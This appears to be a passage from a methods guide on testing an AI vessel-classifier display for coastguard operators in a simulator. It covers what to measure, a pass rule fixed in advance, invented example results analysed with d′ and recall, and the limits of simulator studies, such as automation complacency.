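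Researchers could also test a larger group of trainees first and then check the main findings with the few experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checked findings from earlier experiments by testing formerly licensed reactor operators in a full-scale simulator. A former operator on the research team played the senior operator to keep the experiments comparable. A retired supervisor could play a similar role in the security control room, so that every participant gets the same replies to the same questions.

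### What to record

Newman and Foyle recommend fitting the test to the kind of error the display is meant to prevent. The test should concentrate on detection if the display is meant to help pilots notice things, and on the decision that follows if it is meant to help them assess a situation. The supplier of the AI display claims that showing each vessel's track helps operators understand it, so the test should focus mainly on comprehension and the decision about the patrol boat.

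| Measure | How the tester gets it |
|---|---|
| Perception, comprehension and projection | Twelve probes about vessels in one freeze per scenario, scored by level |
| Joint detection | Whether the operator sends a patrol to each suspicious vessel in time |
| Needless patrols | Whether she sends one to the harmless vessels that look odd |
| Response time | Minutes from the moment a vessel turns towards the shore to her decision |
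| Workload | Her rating after each scenario |

The tester freezes most scenarios at a random moment. In the last scenario, the tester waits until the operator has acted on the missed vessel or it is too late to act, because asking about suspicious vessels earlier could alert her to it. Published advice recommends more than one freeze per scenario, so the tester should document using only one.

Asking operators straight after the decision also shows whether they took in what they looked at. Manzey and colleagues stopped their simulation as soon as participants had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked what they had seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had looked at. From a log of their mouse clicks alone, all five would have seemed to have checked carefully and understood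 the readings.

The tester also has to correct the detection rate, because the classifier misses one suspicious vessel in four during the test but only one in ten at sea. With the rates from the earlier map display, the raw detection rate would be about 79% in the test, compared with 88.5% at the miss rate found at sea. The tester should weight the results from the old display in the same way.

### Fixing the pass rule

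With seven measures, a supplier can almost always find one that improved. Brysbaert cites simulations of small experiments, with ten people per group, in which three effects were real. At least one effect was statistically significant in 71% of the experiments, but all three were in only 4%. A researcher who reported whichever effects were significant would usually have a result, but it would differ from one experiment to the next.

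The coastguard therefore writes down its rule before anyone sits at a screen:

- **Adopt** the AI display if joint detection and comprehension both improve, with margins of error that exclude zero, and operators send patrols to no more than 10% of the harmless vessels.
- **Fix and retest** it if detection improves but comprehension gets worse, or if significantly fewer operators find the vessel that the classifier missed.
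- **Keep the old display** for now in all other cases.

Requiring two improvements makes the test harder to pass. If each has an 80% chance of showing up and the two are independent, both will show up only 64% of the time. The rule uses the 10-point gain in comprehension to decide how many operators to test, but the measured gain only has to be clearly above zero. A rule that required a measured gain of 10 points would often reject a display that meets the requirement, because if the true gain is exactly 10, the measured gain will fall below 10 about half the time.

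The condition about the missed vessel is the weakest, because it depends on one vessel per operator and display. If the AI display cut the share of operators who found that vessel from 60% to 30%, the test would detect the drop only about six times in ten.

### Four possible results

The table gives invented results for the old display and for four ways the AI display might turn out. The last row is for a test with 12 operators, and the other rows are for tests with 36.

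| | Joint detection | Needless patrols | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old display** | 70% | 5% | 70% |
| Better detection, worse comprehension | 88% | 5% | 58% |
| Better comprehension, similar detection | 72% | 5% | 82% |
| Better detection, more needless patrols | 85% | 15% | 71% |
| Small gains, 12 operators | 76% | 5% | 74% |

**Better detection, worse comprehension.** Operators catch more smugglers but understand less about them, probably because they are following the alerts. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares automation to a tree: it helps while it stands, and the higher it stands, the harder it falls. The coastguard can calculate how far the classifier's recall (r) would have to fall before the old display was better. If operators act on 95% of correct alerts and find 30% of missed vessels, the two displays are equal when

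0.95r + 0.30(1 − r) = 0.70

which gives a recall of about 62%. That is the classifier's recall in a swell in the earlier example. On rough nights the new display would therefore have no advantage, provided operators with the old one did as well as in calm weather. Rejecting the display for good would throw away a gain of 18 points on an average night, so "fix and retest" is the right verdict. The designers could make rough-weather warnings more prominent, for example, or prompt the operator to check vessels without alerts.

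Operators might understand the situation better with the AI display but catch about the same number of boats. The margin of error for detection is about ten points either way, so the test may have missed a useful gain. Response times may help settle this. If operators decided four minutes sooner with the AI display, their better understanding would have some value even without a clear gain in detection in these scenarios. Under the rule, the coastguard would still keep the old display for now, and a second test with more suspicious vessels would be a reasonable next step.

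If the AI display increases both detections and needless patrols, operators may only have become more willing to send a boat. The measure d′ shows how well they tell smugglers from fishermen. With the old display, a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% give a d′ of about 2.2. With the AI display, rates of 85% and 15% give about 2.1, so operators are no better at telling the two apart. The coastguard could probably get much the same result by keeping the old display and telling operators to send boats more readily.

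With 12 operators and a margin of error of 13 points, a 4-point gain in comprehension doesn't show whether the new display is better. The coastguard therefore keeps the old display, and should give its reason as "the case for change is unproven".

### What two days in a simulator can't show

Habits take longer to form than a laboratory experiment lasts. Manzey and colleagues found that it made no significant difference whether the aid had been right five or 20 times before it failed, but they caution that such effects develop over months and years in real work. Experience alone is unlikely to protect the staff. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds complacency in both experts and novices and reports that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Six months after the display enters service, the tester could add a simulated boat to the live picture and see whether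 anyone finds it. The supervisor would have to know about the test so that nobody sends a patrol to look for the boat.

People may also behave differently when the danger is real. Newman and Foyle describe two experiments in which a pilot's head-up display, which projects symbols over the outside view, didn't line up with the real world. In a simulator, the pilots ignored the display and flew by the outside view, but in the air they did the opposite. A coastal operator who overrules the classifier in a simulator might not do so when a mistake could kill people.

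The smugglers will change their methods too. The tester bases the scenarios on known tactics and can ask a colleague from another coast to invent a few more. Operators who handle those may still miss a tactic that nobody on the test team thought of.

Finally, the results apply only to the version of the classifier that was tested. Suppose an update raises recall in calm seas from 97% to 99% but leaves it at 62% in a swell, raising overall recall from 90% to about 92%. Because operators see fewer misses, they search less and find only 10% of the vessels the classifier misses, instead of 30%. Joint detection would then fall from 88.5% to about 88% overall, and from 70% to 63% in a swell. The developers would see only the improvement in recall when they tested the update on their recordings.
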